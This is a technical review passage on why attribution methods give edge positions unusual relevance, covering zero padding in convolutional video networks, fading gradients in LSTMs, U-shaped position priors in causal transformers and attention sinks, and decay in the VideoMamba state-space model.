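Real networks start from random weights, not equal ones. Luo and colleagues show that in a linear network the derivative then has a mean of zero and a variance that follows the same route counts. They extend this to ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, by assuming that each unit's on-off state is independent of the weights. In an untrained network, sensitivity with squared derivatives should therefore reproduce the route counts, while sensitivity with absolute derivatives should roughly follow their square roots, which makes the dip shallower. In the two-layer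 example, absolute derivatives would give frame 1 75 per cent of a middle frame's score instead of 56.

The same count works for C3D, using the layers that Tran and colleagues list and assuming padding in time throughout. If both members of each pooled pair are treated alike, frames 1 and 16 each get a share of 0.022, and frames 8 and 9 each get 0.085. The measured deep Taylor profile of the untrained network also dips at the edges, but only about half as deeply. Deep Taylor decomposition probably softens the dip because it conserves relevance. A unit at the edge divides its relevance between two real inputs instead of three, so each gets a larger part. If the count is right for sensitivity, training raised frame 1's share of sensitivity about sixfold, from 0.022 to 0.136.

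### How zeros tell a network where the edge is

If every frame of a clip has the value 1, the first layer of the two-layer network outputs 2, 3, 3, ..., 3, 2 and the second outputs 5, 8, 9, ..., 9, 8, 5. These activations are the same numbers as the route counts. A later layer can use them to distinguish the edge position, the one next to it and those further in, even though all the frames are identical. Each additional layer carries this signal one position further inward, and pooling brings it even closer to the centre.

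*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) explains why real data do not obscure the signal from zero padding. A pixel drawn from a continuous range is almost never exactly zero, so a strip of exact zeros identifies the border with certainty.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether trained image classifiers encode position. They froze each classifier and trained a small module on its internal activations to produce a map that brightens steadily from one side of the image to the other. The rank correlation between the module's output and the true map was 0.74 with the classifier VGG16 and 0.93 with a deeper network, ResNet-152. With ResNet-152 it was 0.99 on an entirely black image, so the position information did not come from the image's content. Without a classifier, the module's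 correlation was 0.01.

Removing the padding from VGG16 lowered the correlation to 0.38, but the network had been trained with padding, so removing it may also have damaged other features. Results from the module alone are easier to interpret. Adding one ring of zeros raised its score from 0.01 to 0.27, and two rings raised it to 0.40. In a larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) concluded that a network without padding cannot encode position at all.

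Once a network can detect where the edge is, training can increase or reduce the edge's weight. Alsallakh and colleagues found a reduction in a traffic-light detector that detected a light in one frame of a road scene but missed it in the next, after the image had shifted slightly. When they fed the detector an input of zeros, its activation maps showed lines along the borders, which thickened in deeper layers. A clearly visible light in the affected band scored 7 per cent, and moving the scene up or down made it detectable again. Retraining with mirrored borders instead of zeros raised the detector's average precision from 50 to 57 per cent at the usual overlap threshold.

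Newer work confirms that padding leaves traces in trained networks, and that training can compensate for them. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) compares several kinds of padding in a network that sharpens images. The network learned to keep the extra error near the border about the same for all of them, even for zeros, which are exceptionally poor estimates of the missing pixels. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) describes a group of units that responded strongly to every stimulus. These were padding artefacts at the edges of the feature maps, and they disappeared when the analysis sampled only central regions. The paper keeps them in its main analysis, arguing that they are part of how the network normally works. By the same argument, if padding makes a network depend more on its first frame, a faithful attribution should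 show it.

*Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) reports that a convolutional network for steering drones performed about as well without its explicit position coding. The paper attributes this to zero padding, which it says already supplied the position. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on earlier findings by Islam and colleagues, and the paper did not test it in the planner.

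### Padding in time

These results all concern images. On a time axis, zeros can make up much more of what a unit receives. *Empirical Results for Adjusting Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (2025), which studies networks that imitate audio effects, warns that a convolutional network with a long reach may compute its outputs mostly from zeros unless the training sequences are long. It adds that zero padding can cause discontinuities large enough to hear at the start of each block of sound. One remedy is to store the last samples of the previous block and use them as padding.

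The best evidence that video networks come to depend on zero padding in time comes from Hedegaard and Iosifidis (2021), *Continual 3D Convolutional Neural Networks for Real-time Processing of Videos*. They converted trained networks, without retraining them, to process video frame by frame, which meant removing the padding in time. Accuracy on Kinetics fell from 64.7 to 60.2 per cent for the small X3D-S network and from 67.2 to 62.8 per cent for the larger X3D-M. The conversion also spreads the network's view over more frames, so removing the padding may not account for the whole loss.

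The start-up experiment isolates the effect of padding better. A converted network begins with zeros in its memory, and each incoming frame replaces some of them. X3D-S's accuracy peaked at 51.6 per cent after 41 frames, when the remaining zeros matched the padding used in training, then settled at 49.2 per cent as real frames replaced those zeros too. X3D-M's accuracy fell from 57.6 to 56.2 per cent in the same way. Accuracy fell because the networks had been trained with zeros at the edge.

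Hedegaard and Iosifidis measured accuracy, not relevance, and Alsallakh and colleagues left one-dimensional networks to future work. No published study seems to have compared relevance profiles under different kinds of temporal padding, so it is still unclear whether padding causes the border effect in C3D.

### Why recurrent networks favour the latest steps

A recurrent network reads one step at a time and computes each state $h_t$ from the previous state $h_{t-1}$ and the current input $x_t$. If the readout uses only the last state $h_T$, the chain rule gives the influence of step $t$ as

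$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T}\,J_T\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

Each factor $J_i$ is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of state $h_i$ with respect to the previous state. The product for the first step contains $T-1$ of these factors, and the product for the last step contains none. If each factor shrinks the vectors it multiplies, influence falls geometrically towards the start of the window.

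The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, slows this decay with a separate memory $c_t$:

$$c_t = f_t\odot c_{t-1} + i_t\odot\tilde{c}_t,\qquad h_t = o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new content and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ all lie between 0 and 1. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, expanded the Jacobian and dropped the terms that pass through a weight matrix, which die out over many steps if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1. What remains is

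$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t\odot\big(1-\tanh^2(c_t)\big)\odot f_t$$

The paper correctly concludes that the forget gate controls how much influence survives, but its formula makes the decay too fast. The memory goes from $c_{t-1}$ to $c_t$ without passing through $h_{t-1}$, so the output gate and the tanh term should count once, at the readout, and not at every step. Along the memory path, the derivative is approximately the product of the forget gates, $\partial c_T/\partial c_t \approx \prod_{i=t+1}^{T} f_i$. If the output gate and the tanh term are both 0.8 and the forget gate is 0.95, the published formula leaves 0.7 per cent of the influence after ten steps, while the memory path leaves 60 per cent.

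Even so, the influence of early steps fades. With a forget gate of 0.95 and a window of 100 steps, the first step has $0.95^{99}$, or about 0.6 per cent, of the last step's influence, and the last 20 steps account for 65 per cent of the total. Squaring the derivatives reduces the first step to 0.004 per cent of the last. Influence fades faster in an untrained network with small weights and zero biases, because the forget gate starts near 0.5, which leaves 0.1 per cent after only ten steps.

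A bidirectional network adds a second recurrent network that reads the sequence from the end to the start. If the readout joins the final states of both, the influence of step $t$ is proportional to $0.95^{T-t}+0.95^{t-1}$. In a window of 100 steps, each end has about six times as much influence as the middle. An untrained network of this kind would show a border effect even without padding or a need to compensate for missing context.

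Ismail and colleagues found no such U shape. In their tests with planted signals, a bidirectional LSTM was biased toward late steps almost as strongly as an ordinary one, and it classified sequences with an early signal at chance level. The most likely reason is that the readout took both states at the last time step, when the backward network had processed only one input and held no information about the start. A readout that used the backward network's final state should have picked up an early signal easily.

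Averaging the states over all time steps changes the profile again. The last step now gets the least relevance, because its input influences only one state, while an early input influences every later state. The table shows the default shares as multiples of the uniform reference. The convolutional rows use 16 frames, and the recurrent rows use 100 steps and a decay of 0.95 per step.

| Network and readout | First | Middle | Last |
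|---|---|---|---|
| Two width-3 layers, zero padding, summed | 0.60 | 1.07 | 0.60 |
| The same without padding | 0.15 | 1.33 | 0.15 |
| The same, repeating the end values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two causal width-3 layers, summed | 1.14 | 1.14 | 0.13 |
| C3D, route count | 0.36 | 1.36 | 0.36 |
| Recurrent, last state | 0.03 | 0.39 | 5.03 |
| Bidirectional, both final states | 2.53 | 0.40 | 2.53 |
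| Recurrent, average of all states | 1.23 | 1.14 | 0.06 |

### Attribution methods that need not fade with the gradient

Ismail and colleagues used the plain gradient as a proxy for more complex methods because Ancona and colleagues had shown that one form of LRP is equivalent to a gradient with modified derivatives. But modifying the derivatives can change the rate of decay.

Suppose a memory keeps 95 per cent of its content at each step, and the only non-zero input comes at step 1 of 100. The plain gradient gives step 1 a share of 0.03 per cent and the last step 5 per cent, because a new input at the end would have far more influence. LRP traces the final memory's content back to its source. After step 1, each step's content comes entirely from the step before, so step 1 gets all the relevance. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same answer as LRP, since inputs equal to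 the baseline get nothing and the scores must add up to the output. Both answers are correct, because the gradient measures influence and the other two methods measure contribution.

If every step has the same input, LRP and integrated gradients lose their advantage and show exactly the same geometric decay as the gradient. This decay is correct, because the older inputs contribute less.

Attribution methods also give different results for saturated units. When a tanh unit receives an input of 3, its output is 0.995 and its derivative is 0.01. LRP replaces the derivative with the ratio of output to input, which is 0.33. For a single unit, integrated gradients also gives 0.33. A chain of saturated units can therefore reduce the gradient of an early step to almost zero while LRP and integrated gradients still assign that step relevance. LRP also needs a convention for dividing relevance between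 the factors of a product, such as forget gate times memory. If the memory gets all the relevance, the gate's value reduces the amount passed back only where relevance is split between new input and old content.

### What training can undo

Assuming equal or random weights, one can derive the default relevance profile for a given network, readout and method. A frame with no route to the readout has zero relevance whatever the weights are, as happens in the causal network that reads only its final position. All other shortages of relevance in the profile depend on the weights, so training can change them.

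Luo and colleagues found that training widened the effective receptive field of a network that labels street scenes pixel by pixel, from about 100 pixels across to almost 150, out of a possible 505. In recurrent networks, training adjusts the forget gates. Raising a gate's value from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the share of the first step's signal that remains at the end of a 100-step sequence from 0.6 to 37 per cent. But training does not always adjust the gates enough. Ismail and colleagues trained an LSTM on brain scans of people who performed a task and then rested. The resting period contained no information about the task, yet it accounted for more than 70 per cent of the inputs with the highest gradient scores.

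C3D's profile went further and inverted, with more relevance at the edge frames than in the middle. The padding signal can cause this, but so can filters that don't detect the edge at all. Suppose that the first six of C3D's eight filter layers each copy the preceding time step, and the last two copy the current one. Each of the first six layers then shifts the content one step later, and pooling makes each step span more frames in the later layers. Content from every frame after the second is shifted past the end of the clip, so the readout depends only on frames 1 and 2. Mirror-image filters would do the same for frames 15 and 16, and a network with both would have an extreme border effect on any clip, moving or still. Trained filters are surely less tidy, but comparing the weights that C3D's filters give to the previous, current and next time steps would show whether they tend to shift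 content outward in this way.

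## Why causal transformers give the first and last tokens most influence

In a causal transformer, the earliest tokens have the most routes to the output because every later token can pass on their content, whereas frames near the ends of a convolutional network's window have fewer routes than those in the middle. The last token is influential because the network computes the next word from that token's own state, which each layer adds to without erasing. Together, these mechanisms can give a network a U-shaped position prior before any training. Work from 2025 and 2026 supports this account for gradient influence. But the U shape is not inevitable, and it doesn't by itself explain why language models miss facts in the middle of a long text.

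### Two layers by hand

In an attention layer, every token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of one token's query with another's key is a score, and the softmax function turns a token's scores into positive attention weights. The layer then uses these weights to average the value vectors for that token. The causal mask hides all later tokens so that the model can't use the token it has to predict.

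In an untrained network, queries and keys are random and the scores are close to zero. Each token therefore attends about equally to every token it can reach. For four tokens, the weights are

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13&0\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}$$

After one layer, the last token's state contains a quarter of each token, so there is no edge effect. In the second layer, it averages four states that are already mixtures. Token 1 makes up all of the first state, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so its weight is

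$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)=0.52$$

The same sum gives 0.27 for token 2, 0.15 for token 3 and 0.06 for token 4. The last token gets the least because its content has only one route, from itself to itself in both layers.

Real transformers also have residual connections, which add the attention output to the state the token already has. If each contributes half, as in Abnar and Zuidema's rollout, a layer's matrix is $N=\tfrac12 I+\tfrac12 M$, and two layers give

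$$N^2=\tfrac14 I+\tfrac12 M+\tfrac14 M^2$$

A quarter of the last token's final state bypasses attention in both layers, so token 4 gets 0.25 from the bypass, 0.125 from one attention step and 0.016 from two, for a total of 0.39. Token 1 gets 0.125 from one attention step and 0.130 from two, or 0.26, as in the earlier rollout example.

Positional encoding changes these numbers by making attention depend on distance. ALiBi subtracts a fixed penalty from the attention score for each token of distance. Rotary positional encoding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so the score depends on the distance between them. The table gives the last token's weights with and without an ALiBi penalty of 0.8 per token.

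| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, attention only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers, half residual | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Six layers, half residual | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Two layers, attention only, penalty 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Two layers, half residual, penalty 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Only one of the five rows is U-shaped. Depth increases the influence of the first token, while the residual path and the distance penalty increase that of the last. Any theory of the profile has to explain how these effects balance in a real network.

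### Does influence collapse onto the first token?

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, analysed attention without residual connections. They prove that, as layers accumulate, the first token's cumulative weight approaches 1 for every token in the sequence. The reason is that softmax never returns exactly zero. If every permitted weight is at least $\epsilon$, each layer transfers at least that fraction of the later tokens' remaining weight to token 1. None of it comes back, because token 1 attends only to itself. After $t$ further layers, the weight of token $j$ is at most

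$$C\,\big(1-(j-1)\epsilon\big)^t$$

where $C$ is a constant below 1. Limiting attention to a sliding window slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it, since content can still reach the end of the text in several hops. If all tokens may attend to the first $K$ tokens, as in models with a fixed prefix, the weight collapses onto those $K$ tokens together.

Distance penalties counteract the causal mask's bias toward early tokens. With an ALiBi penalty of $m$ per token, Wu and colleagues show that after $t$ layers the weight of a token $x$ positions back is of the order of $\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx}$. The binomial coefficient counts the routes through the layers from that token to the last one, and the exponential is the penalty for the distance. The product peaks at about $x=t/(e^m-1)$, which is about 19 tokens before the end for 24 layers and a penalty of 0.8. The peak moves further back with more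 layers and closer to the end with a stronger penalty. RoPE has a similar but much weaker effect in their analysis.

Trained language models don't show the predicted collapse. According to both 2026 theories below, Wu and colleagues left this mismatch as an open problem. Both theories solve it by putting the residual connections back.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replace the fixed half with a proportion $\lambda_t$ that they measure in each layer $t$:

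$$R_t=(1-\lambda_t)I+\lambda_t A_t,\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{\lVert X_t\rVert+\lVert a_t\rVert-\lVert X_{t-1}\rVert}{2\lVert X_t\rVert}$$

$A_t$ contains the layer's attention weights, $X_{t-1}$ is the state before attention, $a_t$ is the update from attention, and $X_t = X_{t-1} + a_t$ is the state after the update. If $a_t$ is a tenth as long as $X_{t-1}$ and at right angles to it, $\lambda_t$ is 0.05, far below one half.

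They prove that the outcome depends on the total $\sum_t\lambda_t$. If the total is finite, later tokens keep some weight at any depth, and if it is infinite, all the weight collapses onto token 1. (The proof assumes bounded weights and excludes layers that wipe out a token's own content.) A constant $\lambda_t$ of 0.05 would therefore eventually cause collapse, but after 24 layers the last token still keeps $0.95^{24}$, or 29 per cent, of its weight through the bypass alone. With a constant $\lambda_t$ of 0.5, it keeps 0.000006 per cent.

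### The profile of an untrained network

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the U shape exists before training and derives it exactly for uniform attention. With $H$ layers, $L$ tokens and no residual connections, the weight of token $j$ is

$$w_j=\binom{L-1}{j-1}\sum_{k=0}^{L-j}\binom{L-j}{k}\frac{(-1)^k}{(j+k)^H}$$

For token 3 of 4 and two layers, this is $3(1/9-1/16)=0.15$, as in the hand calculation. For a long text, one can treat position as a fraction $x=j/L$ of the window. The influence density is then

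$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{H-1}$$

A token's influence is the same at every position with one layer, but with two or more layers it rises without limit towards the start of the text and falls to zero at the end.

With residual connections, $\alpha$ is the share of attention in each layer, the same in all layers. Some routes pass through attention in $r$ of the $H$ layers and bypass it in the others, so the density becomes a weighted sum over $r$:

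$$(1-\alpha)^H\,\delta(1-x)+\sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom Hr\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{1}{(r-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{r-1}$$

The first term is a spike at the last token, produced by the residual path that skips attention in every layer. The sum of the other terms decreases from the start of the text to the end.

The balance between the two ends depends heavily on $\alpha$. With 24 layers, 2,048 tokens and $\alpha=0.05$, the first token has about 9 times its uniform share of influence, a token in the middle has 0.55 times, the second-last has 0.37 times and the last has almost 600 times. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 gives the first token about 80 per cent of all influence and the last less than a ten-millionth, no more than an average token halfway through the text.

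The lowest point is therefore next to the last token, and the right arm of this U is one token wide. Chowdhury also describes the middle as a "factorial dead zone" of order $1/(H-1)!$, which for 24 layers would be about $4\times10^{-23}$. That value comes from the formula without residual connections. With residual connections, the $r=1$ term has no large factorial, and that term alone gives a middle token 0.37 times its uniform share when $\alpha=0.05$.

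The two 2026 papers criticise each other on these points. Chowdhury calls the argument of Herasimchyk and colleagues "partially circular", because they attribute the profile to the architecture but take their mixing proportions from trained networks. This objection is fair against any claim about networks in general, but it applies less to their predictions for particular models, because they measure the proportions without using the influence profiles they want to predict.

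Herasimchyk and colleagues reply in a later version that Chowdhury's formula is a special case of theirs, with uniform attention and constant mixing. They add that it gives a falling curve with a spike at the final position, whereas trained models show a broad rise towards the end. The calculation above supports them. Their objection doesn't affect Chowdhury's main claim, which is about untrained networks.

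None of these theories shows that the U shape must occur. Herasimchyk and colleagues announced a proof that causal transformers produce one in their February 2026 abstract, but the later version proves a narrower result. Under a condition on how attention shifts with position, extra layers move weight towards the start, while stronger residual connections and distance penalties move it towards the end. An appendix gives a counterexample with three tokens, in which the third sends 98 per cent of its attention to the second, and the second attends almost only to itself. In a version of the model with very many small steps and a total mixing of 2, the weights are 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14, so the middle token has the most weight.

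Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, reach the same conclusion using a different method. They treat depth as continuous and track how the squared gradient changes during training. Causal masking can amplify the influence of early tokens, and the residual path can preserve an advantage that the last tokens already have at the output, but neither guarantees a U-shaped pattern. They regard Chowdhury's theory as complementary because it describes the starting point of training, while theirs describes what happens afterwards.

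### Measurements in untrained and trained models

Chowdhury tested the formula on an untrained copy of Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with 24 layers, using texts of 2,048 tokens. Chowdhury added up the model's scores for all possible next words and measured each token's influence as the length of the gradient of that sum with respect to the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the input. The predicted and measured profiles had a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE, the model's positional encoding, left the profile almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.99). Untrained GPT-2 models, which use a different positional encoding, had profiles of the same shape.

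A rank correlation is a poor test of the last token, though. A theory that ranked the other 2,047 tokens correctly but put the last one at the bottom instead of the top would still have a rank correlation of 0.997. The correlation of 0.99 therefore supports the slope down from the first token but gives almost no evidence for the final spike. The evidence for the spike is the plotted curve and the distance between the two profiles, which is only 0.02.

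RoPE makes no difference at this stage because rotating a random vector gives another random vector with the same distribution, so the average attention remains uniform. This argument doesn't apply to ALiBi, whose penalty is fixed and doesn't depend on the weights. An untrained model with ALiBi already attends more to recent tokens, as in the last two rows of the four-token table. Chowdhury is therefore wrong to list ALiBi among methods based on a misunderstanding of where the imbalance comes from.

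Training made the profile more uneven. Averaged over 200 texts, its peak was about 100 times its lowest point in the untrained network and about 1,000 times in the trained one. Training also spread the peak at the end over the last 10 to 15 per cent of the tokens. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators, narrow spikes appeared at the joins only in the trained network. So the trained profile combines a broad U shape with responses to the text.

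To explain why training leaves the valley in place, Chowdhury suggests that middle positions receive smaller gradients and so learn more slowly. This is doubtful, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. It also learns to predict a token at every position, so a token in the middle is recent for the predictions just after it.

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested their theory on ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, five with ALiBi and five with RoPE. They tested each model on three collections of text, using windows of 256 tokens, for a total of 30 settings. In each setting, they averaged the gradient of the predicted word's probability over many texts and compared the resulting profile with three versions of rollout. They measured the distance between two profiles as the average fraction of the window that weight would have to move to turn one into the other.

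| Share of attention in each layer | Mean distance to measured influence |
|---|---|
| All (attention only) | 0.62 |
| One half | 0.60 |
| Measured in the model | 0.09 |

If a rollout puts all its weight on the first token, its distance from the measured influence equals the average position of that influence. A distance of 0.62 therefore puts the centre of the measured profiles a little beyond the middle of the window. The uniform reference, centred at 0.5, would be at least 0.12 away on average. Measured mixing has a smaller distance than that, but the margin may be modest, and adding the uniform reference as a fourth row would make the comparison more informative.

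The results for ALiBi models are the strongest evidence about the architecture alone. The researchers set all scores that depend on the words to zero and kept only the mask, the distance penalty and the measured mixing. For one of these models, Falcon-RW-7B, the prediction's distance from the average profile was between 0.02 and 0.05 on all three text collections, so the words in the text are evidently not needed to predict that profile. The same approach doesn't work for RoPE models because RoPE rotates queries and keys that depend on the words. The predictions for those models therefore use attention contributions measured on real text, which makes them weaker evidence.

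Two details make the overall result less clear-cut. With windows of 2,048 tokens, fixed mixing came close to measured mixing in two ALiBi models (0.18 against 0.16, and 0.15 against 0.14). The result also depends on how $\lambda_t$ is defined. The February version divided the length of the attention update by the sum of the two lengths, which gives a mean distance of 0.24 on one text collection, compared with 0.10 for the newer formula. Neither formula has a parameter fitted to the profiles, but choosing the better of the two after seeing the results is a mild form of fitting.

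Two other results agree with the theory, as the gradient does. Blanking out tokens gave the same ranking of the three rollouts, and rescaling the attention updates shifted influence in the predicted direction.

### Attention sinks

Much of the earlier discussion of first-token effects concerns attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a 2026 survey, defines a sink as a token that receives very high attention but carries little content. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98 per cent of attention heads, the parallel attention patterns within each layer. This token may be the first word or a marker that the software adds at the beginning of every text.

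Both Wu and colleagues and Chowdhury connect sinks with the accumulation of routes to the first token, but routes can accumulate without a sink. In the four-token example, token 1 has a cumulative weight of 0.52 after two layers, although neither layer has a sink and the last token gives token 1 only a quarter of its attention in each. A sink, which is strong attention to the first token within one layer, has to develop in training, but it doesn't require biased data. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks on sequences in which the answer was equally likely at every position, and sinks still formed on the first token.

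In large models, the mechanism depends on more than position. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the first attention layer separates the first token from all later ones. A small set of neurons then gives that token an unusually long state vector, which is associated with high attention. A word repeated many times attracts similar attention, even away from the edge, probably because the first token can attend only to itself, and averaging the values of identical tokens gives the same result as attending to one. A peak caused by a sink can therefore occur in the middle of the window.

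Researchers still disagree about what sinks do. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work that treats the sink as a way for a head to do nothing, which limits how much tokens mix. It also cites more recent work in which the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. On the first view, high attention to token 1 can mean that little content moves. If a head puts 90 per cent of its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero, its update is about a tenth of the normal size. The measured $\lambda_t$ then falls, and the last token keeps more of its own content. Rollout with a fixed weight of one half does not capture this, as in the earlier example with a value projection of zero.

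This is one reason not to treat attention weights as relevance. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, note that averaging the weights over heads gives unreliable estimates of a token's influence. Their method learns how much to weight each head by removing tokens and measuring the effect, and it performs about as well as methods that need many more removals.

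Gradient-type attributions can also concentrate on the first token. *ADAG* (2026), which describes what individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct respond to, found that most of the attribution for neurons in later layers went to the beginning-of-text marker. The paper suggests the attention sink as the cause and leaves the marker out of its input profiles. That is sensible for finding out which words matter to a neuron, but it inflates the other tokens' shares. If the marker holds 60 per cent of the relevance, removing it multiplies every other token's share by 2.5. It also hides how much the neuron depends on the marker, and that dependence may be real even though the marker has no meaning.

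### When a U-shaped attribution is correct

A gradient attribution for a language model may show high relevance at both ends of the input. If the model has the position prior derived above, changing the first or last token changes the output more than changing one in the middle. The attribution then reflects each token's influence correctly, and altering the method to flatten the profile would make it less accurate.

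The depth of the U still depends on the method. In the two-layer example with residual connections, the gradient gives shares of 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39, while the squared gradient gives 0.23, 0.13, 0.09 and 0.54. Because this small network is linear, gradient times input and the basic form of LRP would reproduce the gradient's shares if all tokens had the same value. In a trained transformer, both methods can differ from the gradient because attention weights also depend on the input.

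Even in a correct influence profile, the words with the most influence are not necessarily the most informative. The untrained Qwen2 network has a U-shaped profile although it has learned nothing about language. An untrained copy is therefore a better reference for a trained model than a uniform profile. The comparison shows a broad rise over the last tenth of the text and spikes at document joins, both of which come from training.

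### Influence is not retrieval accuracy

"Lost in the middle" originally referred to a finding about accuracy. Chowdhury traces it to tests by Liu and colleagues in 2023, in which GPT-3.5 and Claude answered questions less reliably when the relevant document was in the middle of the input. The two 2026 theories use the same name but don't predict how often a model will find a fact. Chowdhury states that the gradient does not directly measure retrieval accuracy, but also calls retrieval from the middle "structurally hostile". Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection with accuracy to future work.

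An average profile can be steeply U-shaped even if retrieval is perfect. For every question, a model could give a quarter of its influence to the first token, a quarter to the last and half to the token between them that contains the answer. If the answer is equally likely to be at any middle position in a window of 2,048 tokens, each of those positions averages only 0.00024. The peak-to-trough ratio is then about 1,000, the same as in the trained Qwen2 model, even though the answer has more influence than any other token every time. Detecting this would require aligning the profiles by the answer's position before averaging them.

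Experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that the training data also affect accuracy. They trained small networks to find which of eight labelled items matched a query. When the training data had no position bias, deeper networks did better if the answer came early. Accuracy was U-shaped only when the training data put the answer at the beginning or the end and the model had a positional encoding. The networks had no residual connections, so they lacked the mechanism that favours the last token in the 2026 theories. The experiment shows that biased data can produce a U-shape in accuracy without that mechanism, but it does not show how much of the effect in large language models comes from their training text.

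## Noise clips and first-frame counts in a video state-space model

VideoMamba is a video classifier that processes every clip forwards and backwards. In the backward direction, its readout comes directly after the first frame. Three common attribution methods give this frame the highest relevance more often than chance. Two of them also favour early frames when the clip is pure noise, so the footage can't be the only cause. But the network's memory fades with distance, so the attributions may be accurate.

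### Why the first frame is closest to the readout

A state-space model is a recurrent network with a linear memory update. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made the update selective, meaning that the network computes its coefficients from the current input:

$$h_t=\bar A_t h_{t-1}+\bar B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t,\qquad \bar A_t=\exp(\Delta_t A)$$

The entries of $A$ are negative, so those of $\bar A_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and work like an LSTM's forget gate. A large step size $\Delta_t$ replaces the old memory with the current token, while a small one leaves the memory nearly unchanged. For a memory of size one, Gu and Dao show that the update can be written as $h_t=(1-g_t)h_{t-1}+g_t x_t$, with a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1.

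*VideoMamba* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied this to video. The model cuts each frame into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a frame of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens. The sequence starts with an extra "class token", whose final state is the readout, followed by the patch tokens frame by frame. Each layer scans the sequence once in each direction.

The frames of a 16-frame clip are numbered 0 to 15. In the forward scan, the class token comes first, so no information from the video can reach it. The backward scan runs from frame 15 to frame 0 and then reaches the class token, so frame 0 is the last content to enter the memory before the readout.

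Lu, Salah and Poppe (2024), in *Snakes and Ladders*, call the fading of older tokens "historical decay" and argue that scanning in both directions effectively avoids it, because every position then receives a contribution from every other. This doesn't help the class token, because in the first row of their combined matrix, which corresponds to its position, the other tokens contribute only through the backward scan.

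If $s$ counts positions in the order of the backward scan, the memory at the class token is

$$h_{\text{class}}=\sum_s\Big(\prod_{r>s}\bar A_r\Big)\bar B_s x_s$$

Suppose each token's content is multiplied by 0.999 at every later step. After one frame of 196 tokens, $0.999^{196}$, or 82 per cent, remains. Frame 15 is 2,940 tokens further from the readout than frame 0, so its weight is $0.999^{2940}$, or about 5 per cent, of frame 0's. If all 16 frames contribute equally before this decay, frame 0 supplies 19 per cent of the total at the readout and frame 15 supplies 1 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent each under uniform weighting.

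The decay factor of 0.999 is invented, but it is about the slowest that Mamba's default settings give at the start of training, when $\Delta$ is between 0.001 and 0.1 and the entries of $A$ are −1, −2 and so on. A factor of 0.99 would give a steeper slope, with even frame 1 keeping only 14 per cent of frame 0's weight. Training can slow the decay, and stacked layers add routes from distant frames, as they do in a causal transformer with a distance penalty, so the slope for the whole network may differ a good deal from this one.

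There is independent evidence that the decay matters in trained networks. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove that influence within one layer falls at least exponentially with distance. This is only an upper bound, and the decay could be negligible over a whole clip if the largest entry of $\bar A_t$ were close enough to 1. But in Mamba models of several sizes, they found that the logarithm of influence fell linearly with distance, both before and during training.

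They also trained classifiers on small images, each flattened into a sequence of 1,024 pixels with a class token at the end. Adding noise to the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67 to 13 per cent, close to chance for ten classes, while adding it to the first 32 cut accuracy only to 66 per cent. One edge of an image is unlikely to be that much more informative than the opposite edge, so the difference must come mostly from position. A transformer showed the reverse pattern. Its accuracy fell from 58 to 45 per cent with noise at the start and to 54 per cent with noise at the end. In VideoMamba's backward scan, frame 0 is in the same position as those last 32 pixels.

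### How MambaLRP and READ trace the scan

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to Mamba. It starts from gradient times input and corrects the three operations that break conservation of relevance. One is a gate that multiplies the scan's output by another function of the input. If the two factors are $2x$ and $3x$ and $x=1$, the product is 6, but gradient times input gives 12, so MambaLRP halves the relevance there. Another is the activation function $x\,\sigma(x)$, in which MambaLRP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant.

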